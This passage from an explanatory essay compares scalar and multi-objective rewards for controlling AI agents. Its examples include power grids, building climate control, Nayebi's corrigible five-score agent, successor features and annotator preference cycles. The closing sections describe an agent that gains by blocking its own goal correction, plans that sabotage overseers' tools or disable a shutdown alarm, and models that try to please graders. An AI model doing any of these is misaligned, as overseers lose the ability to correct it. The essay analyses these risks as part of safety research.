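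Because no scalar Markov reward can express some multi-objective goals, as *The Reward Hypothesis is False* argues, separate values look like a natural remedy. Ding and colleagues tested them on a goal with a threshold. A spaceship flies to a planet and back. On each leg it can take an indirect route that always succeeds, a direct route that succeeds 90% of the time, or a teleporter that takes no time and works 85% of the time. The agent should find the fastest plan with at least an 88% chance of completing the trip. These are four of the nine possible plans:

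| Outward leg | Return leg | Chance of completing the trip | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Indirect | 0.90 | 14.5 |
| Indirect | Direct | 0.90 | 19.9 |
| Indirect | Indirect | 1.00 | 22.0 |
| Teleport | Indirect | 0.85 | 8.5 |

The agent settled on the correct plan, in the top row, in only 1 of 20 runs. In 13 runs it chose the plan in the second row. Once the ship has reached the far planet, the direct route home has a 90% chance of success, which is above the threshold, and is faster than the indirect route, so the rule selects it. The rule does not count the trips that ended on the outward leg. Two direct legs would succeed only 81% of the time, so the agent has to fly out by the indirect route to stay above the threshold.

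The agent had separate values for success and time but still failed because it applied the rule to each step instead of the whole plan. Noise made its choices less stable, since small errors in the estimates can change them greatly. For example, an action with a true success rate of 0.87 can look acceptable if the estimate is 0.02 too high. When Ding and colleagues reduced the noise by gradually lowering the learning rate, all 20 runs settled on the same wrong plan.

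A penalty for losing the ship gave the agent information about the risk of the outward leg, and with less noise the agent found the right plan in all 20 runs. The fix was fragile. At the usual noise level, the agent found the plan in 10 runs, and in none after the researchers added a stop on the direct outward route. A new algorithm that also tracked trips that never reached the current planet found the right plan in 15 of 20 runs on the original problem.

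No weighted sum would select the right plan either. Let $w$ be the time a completed trip is worth. The right plan beats teleporting out only if $0.05w > 6$, which requires $w > 120$, and it beats the plan with two indirect legs only if $0.1w < 7.5$, which requires $w < 75$. If only averages matter, however, the agent can do better by mixing plans at random. If it teleports out with probability 0.8, takes the indirect route out otherwise, and always returns by the indirect route, it has exactly an 88% chance of completion and an average time of 11.2.

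### A weight that adjusts itself

Constrained methods measure cost and violation separately and adjust the weight between them during training. Suppose the operators want the lowest cost $\kappa$ that keeps the average overload $v$ at or below a limit $\bar v$. The Lagrangian method turns this into

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(\kappa_t + \lambda\,(v_t - \bar v)\big)\Big].$$

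The policy $\pi$ tries to make the sum small, while the weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, moves to make it large. After each round of training, the program updates the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(v_{\text{measured}} - \bar v)\}$$

The number $\eta$ sets how fast the weight changes. If the limit is 1 point, the measured average is 4 and $\eta$ is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.3. If the average later falls to 0.5, the weight drops by 0.05.

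The operators can then state a limit in points of overload and let the program find the weight that balances overload against cost. Within each round, the policy still learns from a single number, and the separate measurement of overload only sets the weight. The method allows violations while the agent learns, and afterwards it limits only the average overload. The weight can also overshoot and oscillate. In some problems it must keep changing after training, as in Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' example with a base and two sites.

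A constraint's shadow price is the cost of tightening it by one more unit. If removing the last point of overload costs 40 euros, a fixed penalty of 50 euros per point will make the controller remove it, but a penalty of 30 euros will not. When the penalty is proportional to the violation, any weight above the shadow price gives the same best policy as the constraint. A designer who knows the shadow price can therefore use a fixed weight.

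### Moving an action into the permitted set

Projection applies the constraint to the action. The policy proposes an action $u$, a model of the system works out the set $F$ of actions that should meet the requirement, and the controller carries out the closest one:

$$a = \arg\min_{a' \in F} \lVert a' - u \rVert$$

Suppose two generators can each relieve an overloaded line, and the line needs at least 6 points of relief. If the policy proposes 4 points from the first generator and none from the second, the closest permitted action is 5 points from the first and 1 from the second. The controller then meets the requirement and still gets most of the relief from the generator the policy favored.

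Unlike an adjustable weight, projection applies at every step from the start of training. It needs a model to translate a requirement on outcomes into limits on actions, and the quality of the result depends on the model's accuracy.

It also doesn't cover the cases where recovery matters most. If the grid is so far outside its limits that no single action can bring it back, the permitted set is empty, and the designer needs a second rule to choose among actions that all leave a violation. Minimising the total violation is an obvious candidate, but it left Zhou and colleagues' grids stuck when they used it as a gate.

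### A comparison on heating and cooling

Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, compared these methods in a simulator of heating, cooling and ventilation. The controller had to keep every room within a comfort band at low cost. A competition score, where lower was better, weighted discomfort at 0.6 and energy cost and carbon emissions at 0.2 each.

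The first comparison was between two planners with the same model of the building. One treated comfort as a hard constraint, and the other added a fixed penalty for discomfort to the cost it minimised. On 30 training scenarios, the best penalty weight scored 0.2% better than the hard constraint. On 48 new buildings, the same weight scored 3.9% worse than the hard constraint, because the shadow price of comfort varies with the building and climate. A weight ten times larger matched the hard constraint on both sets.

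A fixed weight is therefore sufficient if it is large enough, but a large weight also makes the controller sacrifice other objectives for comfort when the trade isn't worthwhile. On the training scenarios, the competition's weight on comfort was about 3.9 times the shadow price. When the researchers recalculated the scores with a comfort weight of 0.006, a planner with a small penalty scored 28% better than the one with the hard constraint.

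They then trained policies by reinforcement learning in three ways. One had the competition score as its reward, which is a fixed penalty. Another had an adjustable weight on discomfort, starting from the same score. The last had a projection layer between the policy and the building. The table gives the average loss per step in thousandths, on four scenarios that the policies had not practised:

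| Method | Loss after 50,000 steps | Loss after 1.2 million | Loss after 3 million | Part of the final loss due to discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 92.3 | 48.7 | 47.1 | 21.2 |
| Adjustable weight | 93.2 | 37.8 | 28.0 | 1.6 |
| Projection | 61.4 | 40.0 | 57.2 | 0.13 |

Projection kept the rooms comfortable from the start, so its policy could begin saving energy while the others were still learning to control temperature. Its energy use and emissions got worse with longer training in both runs that continued that far. Chen and colleagues have not found the cause, but they suspect that training credited the policy for the action it proposed rather than the projected action the building received.

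The fixed-penalty policy never learned to keep the rooms comfortable, even though the penalty was well above the shadow price and the best policy under it would have kept them comfortable. The scalar reward specified the goal correctly but still trained a poor controller. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the signal was too diluted because all the rooms in a building shared one reward at each step.

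The method with the adjustable weight used the same shared reward, however, and worked much better. The weight rose from 1 to 61 in one run and to 50 in the other. A fixed weight of 50 might have worked as well, but the study did not test one, nor did it test a separate reward for each room. The result favours measuring discomfort separately to set its weight, but it is not evidence that the learner needs a vector.

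A good model mattered more than any of these choices. On the competition's hidden buildings, the planner with the hard constraint scored 0.012 and the best learned policy scored 0.035, although the learned policies in that test had trained for only 1.2 million steps.

### Five scores in order of priority

In a strict priority order, each objective only breaks ties left by the one above it, so no exchange rate between objectives is needed. A threshold makes the order less strict by treating all actions that are good enough on the first objective as equal.

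Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses priorities to design an agent that people can always stop or correct, a property called corrigibility. Before acting, the agent can wait for a person to approve or shut it down. Five separate functions, which Nayebi calls utility heads, score each step:

1. Deference is 1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.
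2. Switch access is zero if the agent leaves the off switch as likely to work as before, and negative otherwise.
3. Truthfulness is 1 if everything the agent tells the person is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution is zero if the agent leaves its ability to pursue a range of other goals unchanged, and negative otherwise.
5. Task usefulness lies between $-B$ and $B$.

The agent adds these up with weights $\alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \dots > \alpha_5 > 0$, and the gaps between the weights enforce the priorities:

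$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5$$

Here $|c_{\min}|$ is the smallest penalty the caution score can give. If $B = 1$ and $|c_{\min}| = 0.5$, weights of 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 meet all three conditions. Replacing an unapproved action with waiting then gains 20 points for deference. At worst it loses 12 points for truthfulness, 5 for caution and 2 for the task, so waiting scores at least 1 point higher.

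Nayebi proves that in a single round, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and has the least possible impact, then does the task as well as it can within those limits. The agent does this by maximising one number. The priorities hold because the scores are bounded and the weights are far enough apart. Large weights can reproduce a priority order in a finite problem in the same way.

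The theorem also covers agents with imperfect scores. If the learned total is never off by more than $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ and the agent's choices fall short of the best by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$, the probability of breaking one of the safety conditions is at most

$$(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}})\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1}+\frac{1}{\Delta_2}+\frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right),$$

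where the $\Delta$s are the margins by which waiting, truthfulness and caution win. In the example they are 1, 5 and 0.5. If both errors are 0.01, the bound is 16%. But the weights also multiply errors in the individual scores. If each of the five is off by 0.01, the total can be off by 0.3, and the bound rises above 1 and guarantees nothing.

Planning over several rounds is harder because later rewards might outweigh a violation now. For an agent with discount $\gamma$, the theorem requires every margin to exceed $2M\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $M$ is the largest possible score in a round. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the weights above, the margins would have to exceed 540. Raising the weights also raises $M$, and Nayebi acknowledges that larger weights alone cannot meet the condition for deference when $\gamma$ is one half or more. Nayebi suggests capping the rewards.

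The condition for caution is even stricter. The margin for caution is always smaller than $\alpha_4$, while $M$ is more than four times $\alpha_4$, so the three conditions can hold together only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9. Such an agent gives very little weight to the next round. The allowance for later rounds may be too pessimistic, though. Waiting is available in every round and always earns the maximum score for deference, so an agent has little reason to choose something else now for the sake of later rounds. This argument seems plausible, but it would need a different proof.

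Nayebi presents the separate scores as a way around his proof that no single scalar reward can make an agent corrigible in every environment of a certain class. The proof assumes a reward that is positive in catastrophic states and zero after shutdown, and an action that replaces all later rewards with a larger constant. The agent with five scores also maximises a discounted sum of one number per round. It is corrigible because that number directly rewards waiting and honesty, and because the game has no action that replaces the rewards.

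### Every controller has to pick one action

A threshold rule, a projection and a weighted sum of five scores each produce a single action. This is the best argument for Sutton's remark that there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem. If relieving A is better for one line and relieving B is better for the other, some rule is needed to choose between them, and keeping the objectives separate only postpones that choice.

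The argument is right about the choice itself. Once a rule has picked an action, a controller does not need a vector, because a designer can reproduce the choice with a single score by giving that action 1 and every other action 0.

Whether the controller needs a vector up to that point depends on the rule. In the example with forecasts of (2, 6) and (5, 4), a controller that had kept only the totals, 8 and 9, could not apply a rule about the worse overload. The program also needs a separate measurement of the violation to update an adjustable weight. If operators may change their priorities later, the controller needs the separate values so that it can recalculate the total with new weights.

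When the rule is fixed and the designer knows it in advance, the controller often does not need the vector. In the seven-state grid, an agent that knows its state needs only the number of steps to recovery from each state it could move to. The separate lines must be measured to identify the state, but the agent does not need a separate value for each line. The irrecoverability claim is therefore much stronger when it concerns information the controller loses before choosing than when it concerns the form of the final score.

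### Options that nobody can rank

A designer may also choose not to settle some trade-offs in advance. The product order, for example, leaves (20, 0) and (9, 9) unranked. Critics of incomplete preferences object that the controller may stall, as the product-order gate does when every route to safety makes some line worse, or that it may accept a series of moves that leaves it worse off.

Suppose a controller accepts any move that isn't clearly worse. It moves from (5, 5) to (2, 9) and then to (6, 6), because neither new state is clearly worse than the one before it. Both values are now worse than at the start. A controller that stores (5, 5) can avoid this by rejecting any state that is worse than one it has already left, which is how the filters of Fletcher and colleagues work. The objection therefore applies to controllers without memory.

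Stalling is harder to avoid, and *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) gives a reason to accept some risk of it. Eckersley considers decisions about people's lives and welfare, where reasonable requirements can contradict one another. For example, philosophers have proved that no complete ranking of possible populations satisfies several widely held principles at once. The proofs construct a cycle of outcomes in which each must be better than the next.

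Three overloaded lines can produce the same pattern. Suppose the operators prefer whichever state is better for more lines. Then (1, 2, 3) beats (2, 3, 1), which beats (3, 1, 2), which beats (1, 2, 3), so any complete ranking of these states must break the operators' rule at least once.

Eckersley first suggests leaving some pairs unranked. In a cycle of three states, at least two pairs must stay unranked, because ranking the first state above the second and the second above the third also ranks the first above the third. He also considers an agent that assigns a probability to each comparison. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the $n$ requirements in a cycle, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1. At least one requirement therefore has a probability of at least $1/n$ of being violated, or one third when $n = 3$.

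Eckersley writes that an agent with unranked options may be "left torn and unable to act". It could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, or search for an option that is clearly better, but he considers none of these ideal. If the agent has a probability that each option is best, it can follow a more flexible rule, such as taking the most probable one if it leads by a set margin and asking a person otherwise.

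These suggestions suit a hospital allocating scarce appointments better than a grid that will lose a line in three steps. On the grid, doing nothing is also a decision, and a person may answer too late. The operators could instead give the controller a default, such as choosing the lowest total overload, to use only when time is short and the product order has ruled out no option. The controller would then always act, and its record would show which decisions the product order had not settled.

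Eckersley's argument is also weaker when applied to recovery. Operators who disagree about how to rank (20, 0) and (9, 9) still agree that (0, 0) is better than both. A complete ranking by distance from safety can guide the grid to (0, 0) even if operators still disagree about some of the states on the way. His argument is strongest where no outcome satisfies everyone, which is common in decisions about people but less common in repairs.

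He also conjectures that powerful agents whose goals are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain goals will do so only in response to a probable threat. He proves neither conjecture. Nayebi's agent defers for a different reason. *The Oversight Game* (2025) points out that this agent's design does not require uncertainty about preferences.

### Starved goals and faulty components

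Strict priorities can leave lower-ranked goals with almost no influence. If expected overload ranks first and cost second, the controller will spend a million euros to lower expected overload by 0.001 points, because cost matters only when options tie exactly on expected overload. Thresholds solve this by making ties common, but they bring back the sensitivity to noise that Ding and colleagues found.

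Nayebi's design avoids starvation in another way. An agent that waits, tells the truth and avoids needless impact gets the maximum on the first four scores, so the task score decides among the remaining choices. But the agent still has to wait for approval before each action. If a power line disconnects after three steps and the operator takes four to answer, the agent can't act in time to prevent the disconnection.

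Another objection is that any component can be wrong. Suppose an engineer has entered line A's limit 10 points too low, and relieving A has strict priority. The controller will keep relieving A, which isn't actually overloaded, while B overheats. Under a weighted sum, a large enough overload on B would outweigh the false one on A. A priority order therefore depends heavily on the accuracy of its top component, and in Nayebi's agent no amount of task value can outweigh a faulty deference score.

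However, separate components are easier to check. An operator who sees an overload on A while the line's temperature is normal can suspect that the limit is wrong, whereas a combined total would not show the lines separately. Nayebi proposes a different test for each score, such as factual questions for truthfulness, so that engineers could identify an unreliable one. These tests would not reveal that the scores are ranked in the wrong order.

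### The cost of agreeing on more objectives

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, gives a mathematical argument for keeping the list short. He considers $N$ parties, some human and some AI, who start with different beliefs and exchange messages. For each of $M$ objectives, they must come to agree on its expected value to within $\varepsilon$, with high probability. In the worst case, whatever method they use, the number of bits they have to exchange grows at least in proportion to

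$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon).$$

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of parties quadruples it. The result holds even for perfectly rational parties with unlimited computing power. For one natural class of methods, the minimum is larger and grows in proportion to

$$M N^2\,\bigl[D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon)\bigr],$$

where $D$ is the number of states in the task and $\nu$ measures how far apart the parties' beliefs are at the start. Nayebi concludes that trying to encode all human values is intractable, and that designers should look for a small set that people can agree on. His five scores are an attempt to provide one.

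If the effort required grows in proportion to the number of objectives, that is not a strong reason to prefer one objective to five. The effort becomes prohibitive if the number of objectives is enormous, for example if every state of a large system needs its own. The number of states can matter far more than the number of objectives. If each of 30 lines can be overloaded or not, there are about a billion combinations, and reducing ten objectives to five would only halve the minimum effort.

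Combining the objectives into a weighted sum would reduce $M$ to 1, but the parties would first have to agree on the weights. The bound does not include that step, because Nayebi's model takes the objectives as given and counts only the messages needed to agree on their expected values. The bound also has little bearing on measurements, since thirty meters can report thirty line loadings to a controller without any negotiation. The operators may still need a long discussion to decide which line to sacrifice first.

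## Correcting the goal after a failure

When the grid's operators discover that line B supplies a hospital and should have counted for more than line A, they have to change the controller's goal, because better sensors and new repairs won't help. How quickly they can change it depends partly on whether anyone kept the separate rewards.

### Re-weighting a stored record

Suppose the controller removed 7 points of overload from line A and none from line B on one evening, and 2 points from A and 5 from B on another. If it earned one point of reward for each point of overload removed, it earned 7 on both evenings.

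| Relief on A and B | Equal weights | B counts triple | A counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 0) | 7 | 7 | 21 |
| (2, 5) | 7 | 17 | 11 |

Operators can re-rank the evenings under any new weights only if they stored both scores for each evening, not just the total. If B now counts triple, each of the two evenings stored as a 7 could score anywhere from 7 to 21, depending on how much of the 7 came from B.

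Other records can make up for the missing pairs. If the log includes the loadings on both lines, the operators can recalculate the relief. A second total with different weights would also work. For example, $a+b=7$ and $a+3b=17$ have only one solution, $a=2$ and $b=5$.

Re-ranking past evenings doesn't by itself produce a good controller, because the best policy under the new weights may be one the controller has never tried.

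### Preparing policies for new weights

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a way to prepare for such changes. If $\phi$ is the list of reward components at each step and $w$ the list of weights, the reward is $\phi \cdot w$, the weighted sum. For each policy $\pi$, the agent learns its successor features, which are the expected discounted totals of each component:

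$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k \phi_{t+k+1}\Big], \qquad Q^{\pi}_{w}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)\cdot w$$

Here $Q^{\pi}_{w}(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$. When the weights change, one multiplication per component gives the policy's new value without further experience of the grid.

These values still assume that the agent will follow the old policy afterwards. Suppose a switching action lets the agent then remove either 10 points from A or 8 from B, while adjusting a generator removes 3 points from B. Under a policy trained only to relieve A, the forecast reductions in A and B are (10, 0) for switching and (0, 3) for adjusting the generator. If the operators set A's weight to zero, the generator scores 3 and switching scores 0, even though switching could let the agent remove 8 points from B.

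An agent that has also stored a policy for relieving B has a second forecast for switching, (0, 8), and can choose correctly. Barreto and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value under any of its stored policies:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \; \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot w$$

Apart from estimation errors, the resulting policy is provably at least as good as every stored policy, and its shortfall from the best possible policy is at most proportional to the distance between the new weights and the nearest ones the agent has practised. With $\gamma = 0.9$, exact estimates, and both $\phi$ and $w$ at most 1 in length, no return can exceed 10, and a distance of 0.1 gives a shortfall of at most 2.

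Barreto and colleagues tested the method on an agent that collected three types of object in a simulated building. The value of each type changed every 20,000 steps, for a total of 250 tasks. The agent earned more than twice the average return of a method that reused old policies whole. That method earned about twice as much as ordinary learning.

Some versions of the agent had no list of components. They learned their own features from the scalar rewards in the first 20 tasks and reached good performance sooner than the version with the true list. So an agent can learn the missing structure from scalar rewards if it sees the same events under many different weightings, just as two different totals revealed the relief on each line. A grid controller that has only ever had one set of weights can't learn the structure this way.

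In *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) prove that an agent that stores a convex coverage set of policies has an optimal policy for every weighted sum without further training. Suppose training on each line alone produces policies with returns of (10, 0) and (0, 10). With equal weights, both policies score 5. The agent could be missing the most at this crossing point, so it trains there next. If it finds a policy with returns of (7, 7), the new crossing points are at weights on A of 0.3 and 0.7. The set is complete when training at the crossing points finds nothing better.

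In a test with a simulated robotic arm, the goal changed every 10,000 steps. A standard agent struggled to adapt, while the agent with stored policies did well immediately because it had already been through 15 rounds of training on different weightings.

This kind of preparation suits the "review-and-adjust cycle" that Vamplew and colleagues recommend, in which an overseer reviews the outcome and then changes the agent's priorities. However, the preparation covers only weighted sums of components that someone thought to measure. If the operators discover that transformer noise matters and it was not among those components, they still have to start measuring it and train again.

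### Switching off one motive

*Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* (Byrnes, 2021) proposed a design that requires fewer resources, intended for very capable future AI systems. Many agents have a policy that suggests actions and a value function that predicts how much reward each action would bring. In Byrnes's design, the agent receives the reward components separately and learns a value for each. It adds these values to compare its options and trains the policy on the total as usual. At first, the agent behaves exactly as it would with a scalar reward.

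If an agent scores plans by summing separate components, overseers can see which component makes a plan attractive, while they could tell from a single value only that the plan is attractive. To correct the goal, they can leave a component out of the sum, and the agent will ignore it in its next comparison.

A single value function unlearns more slowly. In the simplest case, the correction moves back one step per episode, so an action ten steps before a cancelled reward keeps its old value for about ten episodes. Byrnes compares this to a person who started watching football to fit in with friends and then suddenly stopped caring about other people's admiration. They might keep watching for months.

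Byrnes expects 20 separate values to add only a few per cent to the system's computation. Separate policies would multiply the computation several times, so his design leaves the policy unchanged. The policy would keep producing old habits for a while, but the corrected values would make them unappealing to the agent. He thinks the design is not a full solution but could probably still be a useful part of a control system, because the agent would almost certainly have to consult its values to form a dangerous new plan.

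*Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar scheme as a model of animal behaviour. In an earlier experiment, rats had learned that a lever signalled unpleasantly salty water. Researchers then gave them drugs that mimic severe salt deficiency, a condition the rats had never experienced, and the rats immediately approached the lever. A learner with one value per lever would have had to taste the salt again before approaching. The paper's model reproduced the rats' behaviour by learning separate values for salt and sugar and weighting them by current need.

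In a simulated room with three objects, only one object was valuable at a time. When the valuable object changed, an agent with a single value had to relearn everything. An agent with separate values adapted quickly, but it still needed some retraining, probably because its learned values were only approximate. Instant correction therefore depends on how well the agent has learned each component before it is re-weighted.

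A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that an agent with a model of its environment would also change its behaviour at once. It could simulate the consequences of each action, find that the cancelled reward no longer counts, and plan for something else. Byrnes replied that the term "model-based" covers too many designs to settle the matter. The objection seems right for an agent that plans all the way to the outcome using a reward function that overseers can edit. But many planners simulate only a few steps ahead and rely on a learned estimate of the value of everything after that, and this estimate would still reflect the old goal.

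Another commenter pointed out that choosing between options requires only a ranking, which doesn't have to come from a single number. Byrnes agreed but couldn't think of a practical alternative that was fundamentally different. This matters little for his proposal, which keeps the components separate only until the agent compares its options.

The lack of a second policy is a bigger limitation. With A's weight at zero, an agent that had stored only the A policy chose the generator and missed the better repair. Switching off a motive would stop Byrnes's agent from pursuing it, but the agent could make the same mistake until its policy and values had adapted to the remaining motives.

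The switch also works only if the agent checks its values before acting. Language models usually produce answers directly from their trained policy, so a habit can outlast the reward that caused it, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows. OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. The company's researchers traced the habit to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

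Because this reward was a separate signal, the researchers could identify and remove it. But the habit had already spread to answers given without the personality, and some of the models' answers had become training data. Correcting the habit therefore also required filtering that data and retraining. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it had the habit too, and developers added an instruction to suppress it in OpenAI's coding tool.

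### Why behaviour does not reveal the components

If nobody stored the components, the operators might try to infer them from what the controller did. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that this kind of evidence often fits many different reward functions, even with unlimited data. They call a reward partially identifiable when the evidence can only narrow it down to a group of candidates.

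For example, a designer can give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and change the reward to

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent gains a bonus on entering a state and loses it on leaving. Over a whole run, these gains and losses cancel, except for a term that depends only on the starting state, which the agent cannot change. The bonuses therefore don't change how policies rank, and an observer cannot tell from the agent's behavior which reward it had.

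Another ambiguity is that two rewards can lead to the same behaviour until the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. A reward of 4 in either state has the same average as a reward of 8 in the first and 0 in the second, so both rewards lead to the same behaviour. If engineers then install equipment that always produces the second state, the action is worth 4 under one reward and 0 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the dynamics have changed, a reward that fitted the old behaviour perfectly can give an action any expected reward. Their proof requires rewards that can depend on the resulting state.

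Human feedback can be more informative. In a common model of human error, people choose the better of two runs more reliably when the gap in return is larger. If they choose one run 73% of the time, its return is higher by about 1. With unlimited comparisons of all possible partial runs, these percentages would determine the reward for every possible transition.

Even a perfectly recovered scalar reward would give only the total, and a total of 7 could come from components (7, 0) or (2, 5). The paper's theorems are about scalar rewards, but one of its general results extends to components: anything calculated from an ambiguous quantity is at least as ambiguous. The total is calculated from the components, and an agent trained on the total gets its behaviour from the total, so we cannot learn more about the components from its behaviour than from the total.

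This ambiguity is often harmless, because operators who want the best policy for the old goal on the same grid can usually use any reward that fits the evidence. But they need to know the reward's components when they want to keep part of the old goal and change the rest.

### Annotators who disagree

The hidden components can also be people's opinions. Developers often train language models by asking annotators which of two answers is better and fitting a scalar reward to their choices. Suppose three annotators rank answers X, Y and Z as follows:

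| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer X to Y, 1 and 2 prefer Y to Z, and 2 and 3 prefer Z to X. Each preference has a two-thirds majority, but together the three form a cycle like the one among three overloaded lines. No scalar reward can therefore match all three majority preferences.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use the same majorities to show how the fitting fails. In the usual model, a two-thirds majority requires a reward gap of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The three gaps around the cycle would then add up to 2.08, but for any scalar reward they must add up to zero:

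$$[r(X)-r(Y)] + [r(Y)-r(Z)] + [r(Z)-r(X)] = 0$$

The best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair.

Dong and colleagues call such preferences "irrecoverable", meaning that no scalar reward can reproduce them. The term has a different meaning when applied to a grid that cannot return to safety. They also show that a more detailed description of each answer lets the reward model distinguish answers it used to treat as identical, but exposes more cycles that it cannot fit. In tests on synthetic data and on real preferences about jokes and sushi, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

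Overseers cannot tell from three equal rewards whether the annotators disagreed or had no preference. Suppose they learn after a failure that only annotator 1 understood the safety risk, and decide to count that annotator's votes three times. X then beats Y by four votes to one, Y beats Z by four to one, and X beats Z by three to two. This removes the cycle, so a scalar can rank the answers, but the overseers can make this correction only if they know who cast each vote.

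### Writing a new reward and retraining

Defenders of scalar reward can answer most of these objections by pointing out that designers can log every reward component and every annotator's votes, even if the agent receives only a total. When the goal turns out to be wrong, the designers can write a new scalar reward and retrain the agent. On this view, the agent never needed the missing information, and the designers only had to keep a record of it.

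The records usually need little storage. Recording the loadings of 30 lines once a minute for a year takes about 63 megabytes at four bytes per reading. The operators can use these loadings to calculate any reward based on line overloads, including rewards nobody had thought of at the time.

Retraining takes longer than changing a weight. The old log may also contain little data on the states a new policy would visit, so the agent may need a simulator or new experience. Meanwhile, the operators can shut the system down, use a simpler controller or add a gate that rejects the worst actions. If one of these is safe, a slow correction costs money but does not prevent recovery.

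The reply fails if the system resists the correction, or if it does irreversible damage before the correction takes effect.

### Resistance and irreversible damage

An agent that pursues its present goal can have a reason to resist a new one. Suppose its current policy has returns of (10, 0), and the operators plan to triple B's weight, which would lead to a policy with returns of (2, 7). The change raises the score from 10 to 23 under the new weights but lowers it from 10 to 9 under the old ones. A capable agent that foresees this and still maximises the old score gains by blocking the change, if doing so lowers that score by less than 1 point. The calculation is the same whether the agent receives one number or adds up two.

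Separate values could help overseers notice a problem, but Byrnes does not expect them to explain an agent's thinking completely. In one of his examples, a plan might either sabotage the overseers' tools or improve the agent's thinking in a way the overseers would approve of. A breakdown by component might show, for instance, that a plan serves grid reliability, but repairing a line and disabling an alarm that might trigger a shutdown could both score highly on that component.

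The unwanted motive may also have no component of its own. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes the worry that AI systems will develop preferences nobody intended and undermine human control to satisfy them. OpenAI's alignment blog gives an example of why such motives are hard to identify. If a model learns that its grader rewards a certain programming style and starts using it, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. OpenAI therefore tests models in cases where the grader rewards one thing and the user or developer wants another. Setting the weight on programming style to zero would not remove a general motive to please graders.

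A vector reward can help if one of its entries directly measures interference with oversight, as the deference and switch-access scores of Nayebi's agent do. But that agent adds its scores into a single number, so the protection comes from what the designer chose to reward, not from having several rewards. The post on cheap preferences suggests satisfying an AI's harmless unintended preferences so that it has less reason to fight its developers, which doesn't depend on the number of rewards either.

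When damage is irreversible, a vector reward helps by making correction faster. Suppose a controller with the wrong goal will destroy a transformer on day 5, and retraining takes ten days. If the operators notice the problem on day 2, changing the weights on a set of stored policies could save the transformer, while retraining would finish too late. If the transformer burns out on day 1, neither method can save it. If the operators can safely switch the controller off on day 2, they can save the transformer and then retrain. The vector therefore matters most for systems that have to keep running while people correct them, such as a grid with no adequate backup controller.
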